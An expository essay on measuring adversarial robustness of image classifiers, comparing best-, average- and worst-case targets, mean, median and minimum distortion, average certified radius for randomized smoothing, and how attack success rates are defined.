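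The L2 row gives an independent check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each value by at most r gives an L2 distortion of at most √3072 × r, or about 55r. Adversarial examples with a mean L∞ distortion of 0.002 would therefore have a mean L2 distortion of at most about 0.11. Yet the attack designed to minimise L2 distortion found a best-case mean of 0.36 on the distilled network. It would have had to miss examples with less than a third of that distortion, on average, which is unlikely given how well it did elsewhere.

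Carlini's dissertation reprints both the 0.0092 and the 0.002, but a reprinted table can carry over an old error. The dissertation also says the L∞ attack performs about equally well on the two kinds of network, which fits neither a fourfold fall nor the doubled worst case. A typo could explain the 0.002. If the figure should be 0.02, for instance, all three cases would agree, but that is a guess. This row is therefore poor evidence that distillation reverses the order.

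### A reversal that only the strongest attack found

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) provide a better example in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, where they ran several attacks on the same networks, both untargeted and towards a given class. Their own attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label, often far from the original. It finds the boundary between right and wrong labels, then follows it towards the original image, solving a small optimisation problem at each step. Attacks that start near the original can stall where a defence has flattened the gradients, but gradients near the boundary are more likely to be informative.

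Three of the networks classify MNIST digits. The first uses adversarial training against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, the second uses a training method with provable L∞ guarantees, and the third uses defensive distillation. The table gives median L2 distortions over 1,000 images. DDN is a faster alternative to the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Attack and goal | Adversarial training | Provable defence | Distillation |
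|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, untargeted | 3.24 | 2.78 | 1.09 |
| Carlini and Wagner, targeted | 4.79 | 4.06 | 2.09 |
| DDN, untargeted | 1.59 | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| DDN, targeted | 2.22 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Boundary-following, untargeted | 1.15 | 1.62 | 1.07 |
| Boundary-following, targeted | 1.70 | 2.31 | 2.05 |

With the boundary-following attack, adversarial training does better than distillation when the attacker accepts any wrong label (median distortion 1.15 against 1.07) but worse when the attacker needs a given one (1.70 against 2.05). Requiring a given label multiplies the median by 1.9 on the distilled network but by only 1.5 on the adversarially trained one. This suggests that the wrong labels lie at more similar distances on the adversarially trained network, as they do for classifier A.

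The reversal does not appear with the other two attacks. Under either one, adversarial training ranks ahead of distillation on both goals, because the attacks overestimate the minimal distortion for the adversarially trained network. That network's untargeted median falls from 3.24 to 1.15 as the attacks improve, while the distilled network's barely changes. Someone using only the Carlini and Wagner attack would have concluded that the choice of case made no difference.

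A better attack could also make the reversal disappear. The untargeted medians differ by only 7%, and all are upper bounds. If the true median for adversarial training were below 1.07, distillation would rank higher on both goals. The comparison also uses L2, whereas the adversarial training was for L∞, so it doesn't show how well that defence does its intended job.

On L1, the provable defence and distillation also swap places, but the gaps are 1% untargeted and 2% targeted, too small to support a ranking. On L0, the three networks rank in the same order for both goals. The L∞ results can't be used to rank the networks, because Brendel and colleagues gave each network its own budget, chosen so that the best attack left accuracy near 50%. An accuracy of 49.1% at a budget of 0.33 and one of 31.2% at 0.1 don't show which network would do better at a common budget.

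### The dispute over Adversarial Logit Pairing

In 2018, researchers disagreed about which case a defence should have to pass. Adversarial Logit Pairing (ALP) is a form of adversarial training that generates an adversarial version of each training image and penalises the squared difference between the two images' logits. The penalty is meant to teach the network that both images show the same thing, not just to give them the same label.

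Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for a network adversarially trained with a logit-pairing penalty, against attackers who knew its weights and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%. All the attacks behind these figures targeted either a random class or the least likely one. The paper uses "worst case" to mean the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks tried, not the accuracy against the hardest target class.

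Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because ImageNet contains very similar classes. An untargeted attack may only change one dog breed into another that looks almost the same, which they did not consider a meaningful failure. They took the recommendation to use targeted attacks from a paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and followed it in both training and testing.

Athalye also co-authored the reply, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018), which argues that the recommendation concerned the evaluation of attacks and does not carry over to showing that a defence is secure. An attack that can force a chosen label is stronger than one that can only cause some error, but a defence that resists only these targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

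By definition, if no wrong label is within the attacker's budget, a randomly chosen one isn't either. But a classifier can resist most random targets and still fail against untargeted attacks, especially when there are many classes. Suppose that for every image, an attacker can reach exactly one of an ImageNet classifier's 999 wrong labels within the budget. The classifier then resists 99.9% of random targets but no untargeted attacks.

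Training on targeted examples can widen this gap. Ordinary adversarial training uses changes chosen to lower the correct label's score the most, so it tends to train the model against the most dangerous nearby label. If the target is instead drawn at random from the 999 incorrect labels, it is the nearest label in only about one in a thousand examples. Training could then move most boundaries farther from the input while leaving the closest one where it was.

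Brendel and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this. Their median L2 distortion for an ALP network was 0.09 for untargeted attacks and 0.51 for targeted attacks, compared with 0.13 and 0.40 for an ordinary ImageNet network. The ALP network therefore appeared less robust to untargeted attacks but more robust to targeted ones. However, it takes smaller images (64 × 64 pixels), so the distances are not directly comparable, and the resolution could account for part of the difference.

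The other fault in the ALP result is that the defence's claim failed even in the setting it covered, regardless of the choice of case. Engstrom and colleagues also ran a targeted attack with random labels in that setting, at the same budget of 16/255. The attack forced the target label on 98.6% of images and left only 0.6% correctly classified. (The remaining 0.8% got a wrong label that wasn't the target.) An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so at this budget the choice of case changed accuracy by only half a percentage point.

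The earlier attacks had mostly stopped too soon. Kannan and colleagues used at most 10 steps. Engstrom and colleagues ran their attack for up to 1,000, and found that raising the number from the released code's default of 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy considerably. ALP had made the loss surface bumpier, so attacks needed more steps to find adversarial examples, but the examples still existed.

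Engstrom and colleagues tested the models released with the code, but the ALP researchers told them that the published results, including the 27.9%, came from different, unreleased models. The reply therefore shows that the released models are not robust and casts strong doubt on the 27.9%, but it does not test that figure directly. The objection to random targets applies to the published evaluation however robust the unreleased models were.

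### Matching the case to the threat

In the invented example, defence A is the right choice when any error is harmful. An unqualified claim that a classifier resists adversarial changes is a claim about the best case. A paper that reports the average case instead uses an easier test without disclosing the change.

B has the highest average distortion, but it may not be the safest defence against an attacker with an arbitrary target and a given budget. If the target is known in advance, the average is unnecessary. A defender worried only about label 3 should compare the minimal distortions for that label (1.2, 1.8 and 2.7) and choose C.

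The worst case mainly tests attacks, and a large value is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Classifier C has the largest worst-case value of the three, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can still change its label.

Many threats fall between these cases. Somebody who alters a handwritten 3 on a cheque gains if the machine reads any digit from 4 to 9, and loses if it reads a 0, 1 or 2. The relevant distance is the smallest one over the harmful labels:

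D_H(x) = the minimum of D(x, t) over all t in H

where H is the set of labels that would do harm. If H contains every wrong label, this is the best case, and if it contains one, it is the distance to that label. This also answers the worry about dog breeds more directly than random targets do: leave the confusable breeds out of H, and let the attacker choose freely among the rest. Suppose label 1 in the invented example is such a harmless confusion. The distances that matter are then 1.1 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.5 for C, so B is the safest of the three, although its best case is well below A's.

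## Mean, median and minimum over test inputs

Once the choice of which wrong labels count is fixed, each test input has one distance, and the hundreds or thousands of distances must be summarized in a few numbers. The examples below use the untargeted distance D(x), but the reasoning also applies to the distance to any label or set of labels.

The usual summaries are all features of one graph, the robustness curve, whose height at a budget ε is the robust accuracy there:

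R(ε) = the share of test inputs with D(x) > ε

The curve R(ε) starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises as the budget ε grows. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed it in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* because a result at one budget depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice. They plot the share of inputs that the attacker can break, 1 − R(ε), so their curve rises with the budget.

Each of the other summaries has its place on the graph:

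- The minimum is the budget at which the curve first drops below 100%.
- The median is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%.
- The mean is the area under the curve.

The mean distance equals the area under the curve R(ε). Each of the n inputs can be drawn as a horizontal bar of length D(x) and height 1/n, with the bars stacked from longest at the bottom to shortest at the top. At any budget ε, the bars longer than ε have a combined height of R(ε), so the stack fills the region under the curve. Its area is the sum of the distances divided by n, which is the mean. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) uses a version of this identity to prove that classifiers must have a small mean distance to error on certain kinds of data.

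### An example with five inputs

Two invented classifiers, P and Q, label the same five inputs correctly.

| | Distances | Mean | Median | Minimum | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 3.0 | **1.0** | 0.5 | **0.5** | **100%** | 20% | **20%** |
| Q | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.72 | **0.8** | 0.2 | 80% | **80%** | 0% |

P has the larger mean and minimum distortion, and Q has the larger median. Robust accuracy is higher for P at a budget of 0.3, for Q at 0.6 and for P again at 1.0.

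P's curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 0.5, then drops to 20% and stays there until 3.0. The area under the 20% section is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which is half of P's mean and comes from a single input. If that input's minimal distortion were 1.5 instead of 3.0, P's mean would be 0.7 and Q would rank first, although robust accuracy at all three budgets in the table would not change.

The median has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the middle value in the sorted list, so Q's median would still be 0.8 if the distortions for its two most fragile inputs fell to zero. The minimum reflects only the most fragile of the five inputs.

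In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues also warn that outliers can make the mean a poor guide to individual inputs. They describe adversarial severity, an alternative by Bastani and colleagues that averages only the distances below a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.72, so the order reverses. But this score can fall when robustness improves. If Q's two inputs at 0.9 moved out to 1.1, they would leave the average, and Q's score would fall to 0.6. Counting every distance above the limit as equal to the limit would avoid this.

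The choice of norm can also change the shape of the curve. For a linear classifier, Göpfert and colleagues prove that switching between L1, L2 and L∞ only stretches or compresses the curve, so the mean, median and minimum all change by the same factor. That factor differs between classifiers, so switching norms can still change which of two classifiers ranks as more robust. With a curved decision boundary, the shape can change too. In one of their examples, every input lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. The L2 curve drops from 100% to zero in one step, and its mean, median and minimum are all 1, but the L∞ curve falls in several steps.

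### When the summaries must agree

Suppose that defence F's curve is nowhere below defence G's:

R_F(ε) ≥ R_G(ε) at every budget ε

Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It guarantees that F's mean, minimum, median and other quantiles are all at least as large as G's. The mean is the area under the curve, which is at least as large for F. The minimum and the quantiles are the budgets at which the curve falls to particular heights, and F's curve never falls to a given height before G's does. If the curves differ at any budget, F's mean is strictly higher.

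As with target classes, only the sorted distances matter, so F can dominate G without being better on every input. Suppose F has distances of 1 and 2 on two images, and G has 1.5 and 0.5. F dominates, but the first image is easier to attack on F, so someone who has to protect that image should choose G.

When two curves cross, one defence has higher robust accuracy at some budgets and the other has higher robust accuracy at others. The mean and median may still rank the defences the same way, but they don't have to. The curves of P and Q cross twice: P is ahead from 0.2 to 0.5, Q from 0.5 to 0.9, and P again from 0.9 to 3.0.

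### What a mean implies about robust accuracy

Some papers report only the mean distortion m. A reader who wants the robust accuracy r at a particular budget ε can bound it using m, but the bounds are often too loose to help.

The inputs that survive the budget each have a distance above ε. They make up a share r of the test set, so they contribute at least rε to the mean, and the other inputs can't contribute less than zero. So m ≥ rε, which gives

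r ≤ m / ε

For a lower limit, suppose that no distance exceeds D_max. The survivors then have distances of at most D_max, and the rest have distances of at most ε, so m ≤ r·D_max + (1 − r)·ε. If m exceeds ε, rearranging gives

r ≥ (m − ε) / (D_max − ε)

For classifier P, m is 1.0 and D_max is 3.0.

| Budget | Lower limit | P's robust accuracy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 100% | none |
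| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | none |
| 0.6 | 17% | 20% | none |
| 1.0 | none | 20% | 100% |
| 2.0 | none | 20% | 50% |

The lower limit is exact at 0.5 because P is the extreme case in the derivation, with four inputs exactly at the budget and the fifth at the maximum. At 0.3 the limit is far too low. The upper limit excludes anything only when the budget exceeds the mean. When the budget equals the mean, neither limit excludes anything.

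The lower limit is even looser for real images, because D_max is large. Two MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, can be up to √784 = 28 apart in L2. Carlini and Wagner's mean untargeted distortion of 1.36 on their undefended network implies that at least 3% of images survive their attack at a budget of 0.5, and at most 45% survive at a budget of 3.

A median limits robust accuracy more tightly than a mean does. At least half of the inputs survive any budget below the median, and at most half survive a budget at or above it. Q's median of 0.8 therefore guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 50% at a budget of 0.6. Q's mean of 0.72 guarantees only 40% at that budget, even if we also know that no distance exceeds 0.9.

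### How misclassified inputs enter the mean

The mean was an early choice of summary. According to Fawzi and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues defined robustness as the average size of the smallest changes that make a classifier get every data point wrong. With errors counted as zero, the mean combines two properties:

mean over all inputs = accuracy × mean over correctly classified inputs

Suppose one classifier has 95% accuracy and a mean minimal distortion of 1.0 on the inputs it classifies correctly, while another has 80% accuracy and a mean of 1.25. If misclassified inputs count as zero, their overall means are 0.95 and 1.00. The second classifier ranks higher despite making four times as many errors, and the overall mean doesn't show whether its lead comes from accuracy or from distortion.

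Fawzi and colleagues' own average is taken over distances to any change of label, so it measures robustness separately from accuracy. They point out that a classifier with the same output for every input is perfectly robust in this sense, but inaccurate. The average was soon used in practice. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published DeepFool, an attack that estimates the minimal distortions needed to compute such an average.

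Another convention is to drop the misclassified inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues do this, as do Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Whether a classifier counts as improved can depend on which of the three conventions is used. Suppose retraining Q moves the decision boundary past its most fragile input, the one at 0.2. Q now mislabels that input, which lies 0.3 from the boundary on the wrong side, and nothing else changes.

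| Treatment of misclassified inputs | Q's mean before | Q's mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Measure the distance to a change of label | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Leave out | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Q has got worse, but its mean falls only if errors count as zero. Leaving errors out also means that classifiers are compared on different test sets. The 12 networks that Bosman and colleagues compared in their first experiments had test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%, so the least accurate one was judged on a smaller and possibly easier set of images. Restricting the comparison to images that every classifier gets right would fix this, but it would ignore accuracy altogether.

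### Minimum, low quantile and median

Misclassified inputs affect the minimum most. If their distortion counts as zero, a single one makes the minimum zero. A classifier with 99% accuracy would get all of 1,000 independently drawn images right about once in 23,000 attempts, so nearly every realistic classifier has the same minimum of zero.

If misclassified images are left out, the minimum is positive, but adding images can lower it and never raise it. A minimum over 100 images is therefore not comparable with one over 10,000. The minimum makes more sense for a support vector machine, a classifier whose margin is traditionally the smallest distance from any training point to the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues contrast that margin with their own average.

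A low quantile still reflects fragile inputs but doesn't depend on just one of them. Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a robustness margin, defined as the largest budget that all but a small share of correctly classified inputs withstand, and suggest 5% as a common choice for that share. If misclassified inputs counted as zero distortion, this quantile would be zero for any classifier with an accuracy below 95%, which is one reason to report accuracy separately.

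Estimating a low quantile, such as the 5% quantile, takes many inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues give a confidence interval that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They sort the distances and use the binomial distribution to choose which two serve as the interval's endpoints. With 100 images, the 95% interval for the 5% quantile runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. In their tests on three MNIST networks, it took at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, and the method was unreliable with fewer than 20.

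The median came into use with minimum-norm attacks. Brendel and colleagues call it the more natural score for these attacks and credit it to Schott and colleagues (2019). One practical advantage is that a median exists as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. Brendel and colleagues chose L∞ budgets that leave accuracy near 50%, so those budgets are rough estimates of the median.

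### Average certified radius

The mean has had its most detailed criticism in research on certified defences. Randomized smoothing, a common defence of this kind, starts from an ordinary classifier and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever label the ordinary one gives most often under that noise. If it gives that label with probability p, the smoothed classifier provably keeps its label for every change with an L2 size below

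certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), for p ≥ 0.5

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of a smoothed classifier's certified radii over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, where certified accuracy is the share of inputs that are correctly classified and certified at a given radius. Since an input's certified radius never exceeds its minimal distortion, the ACR is a lower bound on the classifier's mean minimal distortion.

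Nobody can compute p exactly, so researchers classify N noisy copies of each input and use a lower confidence bound for p. Even when all N copies get the same label, the bound is only α^(1/N), where α is the accepted probability of error. The usual settings are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, which limit the radius to about 3.8σ.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop using the ACR. It surveys 13 papers published between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised their models and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of the ten based that claim on the ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

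**A classifier that ignores its input.** Sun and colleagues first prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. Take a task with K classes and a classifier that always outputs the most common one. It is right on at least 1/K of the test inputs, and noise never changes its output, so each of those inputs gets the largest radius that N allows:

ACR ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) / K

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases. To exceed a target score M, it is enough that N is greater than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The published proof appears to print this fraction upside down.)

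But the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the trivial classifier scores only 0.19 at σ = 0.5 with the usual settings. Reaching 0.76, about the best score of any trained network at that noise level, would take roughly 4 × 10⁵² noisy copies per image. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine the metric in practice when there are ten classes.

The number of noisy copies sampled can alone change which of two classifiers ranks higher. Sun and colleagues show this for two classes at σ = 1. They compare the trivial classifier, which is wrong on half of the inputs, with one that gives the right label with probability 0.9 on every input and is wrong on none. The trivial classifier scores higher with 50 noisy copies (0.565 to 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756) and higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). With the usual 100,000 copies it scores 1.9, while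 the other classifier can never exceed 1.28.

This is a problem with the mean in general. The trivial classifier always predicts the same label, so the minimal distortion of every input it gets right is infinite, and an exact mean would be infinite too. Robust accuracy gives a more sensible result, 1/K at every budget if the K classes are equally common.

**The weight of easy inputs.** The second objection is that the same gain in p can add far more to the radius of an easy input than to that of a hard one. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.7σ. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard input adds the same amount, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme case, a small gain in p on an easy input counts more than 1,000 times as much as the same gain on a hard one.

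Some of the indifference to hard inputs comes from the certificate and would remain under any summary. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, describe a version that also uses the probability of the second most likely label:

certified radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.2, this gives a radius of 0.36σ, where the simpler formula gives none.

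One reply to the objection is that the ACR weighs inputs unequally only when gains are measured in probability. An extra 0.7σ of distance counts the same on every input, and distance is what an attacker has to overcome. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that raising p may not be any easier on easy inputs. Their case therefore depends largely on whether networks have actually gained ACR at the expense of hard inputs.

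The table shows the certified accuracy of trained networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Gaussian training, the simplest method, adds noise to the training images. CAT-RS had the best average certified radius (ACR) until Sun and colleagues introduced their own method, which they designed to exploit the metric.

| Training method | ACR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
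| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| Exploit | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 23.0% |

The curves cross between radii of 0.25 and 0.50. CAT-RS has a 35% higher ACR than Gaussian training but classifies 6.4 percentage points fewer images correctly when there is no attack. At σ = 1, Gaussian training ranks last of the seven methods by ACR (0.534) but first by median, because the other six certify fewer than half of the images at any radius and so have a median of zero. The median is also a weak guide here, since Gaussian training exceeds 50% by only 1.5 percentage points.

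Sun and colleagues also used the size of each image's gradient to measure how strongly the image affects the network's weights. The average gradient for images with p above 0.5 was 0.45 times as large as for images with p below 0.5 after Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as large after CAT-RS.

The exploit makes three changes to Gaussian training. Partway through, it discards the training images on which the network still has a low p. It then trains more often on images with large certified radii. Finally, it adjusts the random noise, keeping its length the same, until the network makes a mistake, so that easy images still contribute to training. At σ = 1, it discarded 42% of the training images and reached an ACR of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved 85% to 97% of the ACR gain that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian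 training.

Discarding hard images did less damage than this suggests. When Sun and colleagues tested each change separately at σ = 0.5, discarding hard images raised the ACR from 0.525 to 0.627 and certified accuracy at every radius they list, including zero. Most of the loss in plain accuracy at this noise level came from the adjusted noise, since every combination without it scored above 68% and every combination with it scored 63.4% or less. At σ = 1, however, discarding hard images lowered plain accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

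Some methods achieve a high ACR without giving up accuracy at small radii. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS matches Gaussian training at radius zero, with 43.6% accuracy, and beats it at all seven larger radii in the results. Judging from these radii, Gaussian training would not score better on any summary of the accuracy curve.

**The proposed replacements.** For fixed N and α, Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius first and then reporting the best certified accuracy that a method reaches there with any σ. Applied to their CIFAR-10 results, which cover σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, this gives:

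| Training method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Exploit | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

Gaussian training now leads only at radius zero. Much of the apparent sacrifice of hard inputs came from comparing methods at one noise level, whereas a user who cares about small radii would choose a small σ. This partly vindicates the methods developed with the ACR, and Sun and colleagues themselves say the field has made real progress. However, no single network achieves all the results in a row of the table, because σ varies across the row.

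For comparisons in which N or α may vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large N. Readers can then compute certified accuracy for any other N and α without rerunning the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 noisy copies and α = 0.01 requires a p of at least 0.81, which the exploit network reaches on 31.6% of images.

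One model then counts as better than another only if it has a larger share of inputs above every value of p from 0.5 to 1. This is stochastic dominance again, and it leaves many pairs unranked. At each of the three noise levels, Gaussian training is ahead for p between 0.5 and about 0.65, so no other method counts as better than it. The test also works only for models with the same σ, since a p of 0.99 at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of 0.58, while a p of 0.8 at σ = 1 certifies 0.84.

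### The measured shape of distortion distributions

How often the mean and median disagree depends on how minimal distortions are distributed over inputs. Bosman and colleagues measured this distribution with a complete verifier, searching for each image's critical ε, the largest L∞ budget at which the network provably keeps the correct label. In theory, this equals the minimal distortion. They tested 200 budgets between 0.001 and 0.399, so their values are lower bounds, usually within 0.002 of the true value.

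The first experiments covered 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks and the first 100 training and 100 test images, excluding those that a network misclassified. The search ran two verification queries at once, since the result of one often makes the other unnecessary. It still took an average of about 3.5 hours of processor time per training image. In 61 of the 2,301 combinations of network and image, time-outs or other errors left a wider gap.

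For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long tail of very robust inputs, which pulls the mean above the median:

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If two networks have different values of s, their curves cross exactly once. Suppose one has a median of 0.050 with s = 0.3 and another has a median of 0.045 with s = 0.8. Their means are 0.052 and 0.062, so the second network ranks higher by the mean and lower by the median. Its most fragile inputs are also much weaker, with a 5% quantile of 0.012 compared with 0.031. P's single outlier at 3.0 is therefore an exaggerated form of something that ordinary networks may well show.

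The exact shape of the distribution is in dispute. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes a normal distribution, which is symmetric and so has equal mean and median. The paper's approximate radii for 100 inputs per network passed a normality test on 25 networks and failed on 9. The exact radii, computed for one small MNIST network, also failed the test, although their histogram looked normal.

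Passing a test like this is weak evidence for either distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Bosman and colleagues used measures the largest vertical gap between the measured curve and the theoretical one. With 100 images and the usual 5% threshold, the test rejects the theoretical curve only if the gap reaches about 14 percentage points. Both distributions may fit the middle of the data but not the tails, which matter most for the mean and for low quantiles.

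Defended networks seem to behave differently. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the distributions in most cases, but that most of the resulting distributions weren't log-normal. This limits Kielhöfer and colleagues' proposal to assume a log-normal shape when estimating the robustness margin. The assumption reduced the number of images they needed to compare two networks from about 200 to 100, but all three of their networks were conventionally trained. For CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, complete verification of the larger networks took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

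The distributions for training and test images didn't differ significantly, so the choice between them may matter little for a summary. The choice of images within either set matters more, because an image that is fragile on one network tends to be fragile on others. Two papers that use different samples of 100 images could therefore report different means for the same network. The correlation in fragility between networks was weaker on test images, and some images that were easy to attack on one network needed a considerably larger change on another.

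In a preliminary study of MNIST classifiers, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) found that the distribution of minimal distortion differed significantly between classes in most cases. A mean or median over the whole test set can therefore be high even when one class is much easier to attack than the rest. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition model that has a high average certified radius (ACR) but never learns to recognise certain difficult faces.

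## What attack success rate adds to a distortion figure

Computing a mean or median distortion requires a distance for every input. When an attack finds no adversarial example for some inputs, there is no distance to record. Readers can learn how often that happened from the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but not from the distortion figure alone.

### What counts as a success

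Two papers can report different success rates for the same attack on the same network because the definition doesn't specify whether the attacker has a budget, which inputs go in the denominator, or which wrong labels count as successes.

Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted attack with a fixed budget gives 600 of those 800 a wrong label. Robust accuracy at that budget is 20%, because 200 images keep their correct label. The success rate could be any of three numbers:

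| Successes | Denominator | Success rate | Robust accuracy equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 images with a wrong label after the attack | All 1,000 images | 80% | 1 − rate |
| The 600 new errors | The 800 images first classified correctly | 75% | accuracy × (1 − rate) |
| The 600 new errors | All 1,000 images | 60% | accuracy − rate |

So success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only if the attack is untargeted, its budget is fixed, and images that the network already mislabels count as successes. (If the network makes no errors on unperturbed images, all three rates are the same.) Counting those mislabeled images can make an attack look more effective than it is, since on this network an attack that changes nothing succeeds on 20% of images.

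Dividing by the correctly classified images removes that credit, but the figure then no longer reflects accuracy on unattacked images. Suppose defence F has 95% accuracy and the attack succeeds on 50% of the images F classifies correctly, while defence G has 80% accuracy and the attack succeeds on 45%. G has the lower attack success rate, but F has the higher robust accuracy (47.5% against 44%). Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a software library's documentation, defines "adversarial accuracy" with this denominator, so G would score higher on that measure.

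Papers also differ on whether the network must classify the original input correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that some papers count any change of label as adversarial. An attack can then succeed by correcting one of the network's mistakes.

The attacker's goal can affect the success rate even more than the denominator does. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method on their undefended MNIST network. The method moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step, and they searched for the smallest step that worked. The attack reached at least one wrong label on 100% of images, a randomly chosen wrong label on 42%, and the hardest wrong label on none. A targeted attack counts as a failure when the image gets a wrong label other than the target, so one minus the targeted success rate can be well above robust accuracy.

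For those three rates, Carlini and Wagner count an attack as a success "no matter how much change was required", so an attack fails only if it never reaches its goal. Such a rate mostly measures how well the search works, because a large enough change can turn any image into a picture of something else.

### Means that leave out the failures

If an attack fails on some inputs, the published mean distortion usually covers only the inputs on which it succeeded. These tend to be the easiest inputs to attack, so the mean can fall because the attack got worse.

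Carlini and Wagner compared penalties on MNIST. The one they adopted, f6, compares logits. Another candidate, f2, makes the same comparison between the probabilities that the network computes from its logits. When a network is confident, a small change to the image barely changes those probabilities, so the search has almost no slope to follow at the start. The table gives the mean L2 distortion over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

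| Penalty | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f6 (logits) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f2 (probabilities) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

With f2, the mean distortion is highest in the best case and lowest in the worst case, the reverse of the expected order. On any single image, the hardest label can't take less distortion to reach than the easiest, so the three means must cover different images. An image presumably counts in the best case if the attack reached at least one of the nine wrong labels, and in the worst case only if it reached all nine. The worst-case mean of 2.93 therefore covers only the 18% of images on which the attack reached every wrong label.

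The worst-case mean for f2 is less than half that for f6, but this doesn't show that f2 is the better attack, because its mean of 2.93 covers only 18% of the images. The images it leaves out are much harder. If both penalties were tested on the same images, and f6 did no worse than f2 on that 18%, then f6 needs an average distortion of at least 6.7 on the other 82%.

Two errors shift f2's mean distance in opposite directions. Its poor search inflates the distances it finds, which raises the mean, and its failures exclude the largest distances, which lowers it. The first error is larger in the best case, and the second is larger in the worst case. In the average case they nearly cancel, so f2's mean is only 7% below f6's, even though f2 fails on more than half of its attempts.

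A mean can be unsafe to use even when the three cases fall in their usual order. Carlini and Wagner also ran f2 with a different way of keeping pixels in the valid range, and got means of 3.97, 8.99 and 10.22 for the best, average and worst case, with success rates of 83%, 63% and 40%. Their most extreme result is for the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, which has a worst-case mean of 0.34 in L∞ at a success rate of 1%, or about ten images.

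Failed attacks can also change which of two defences appears stronger. The invented classifiers P and Q have mean exact distances of 1.0 and 0.72. If the attack fails on P's hardest input, P's mean over successful attacks drops to 0.5 and Q appears stronger, although the failure is, if anything, evidence in P's favour.

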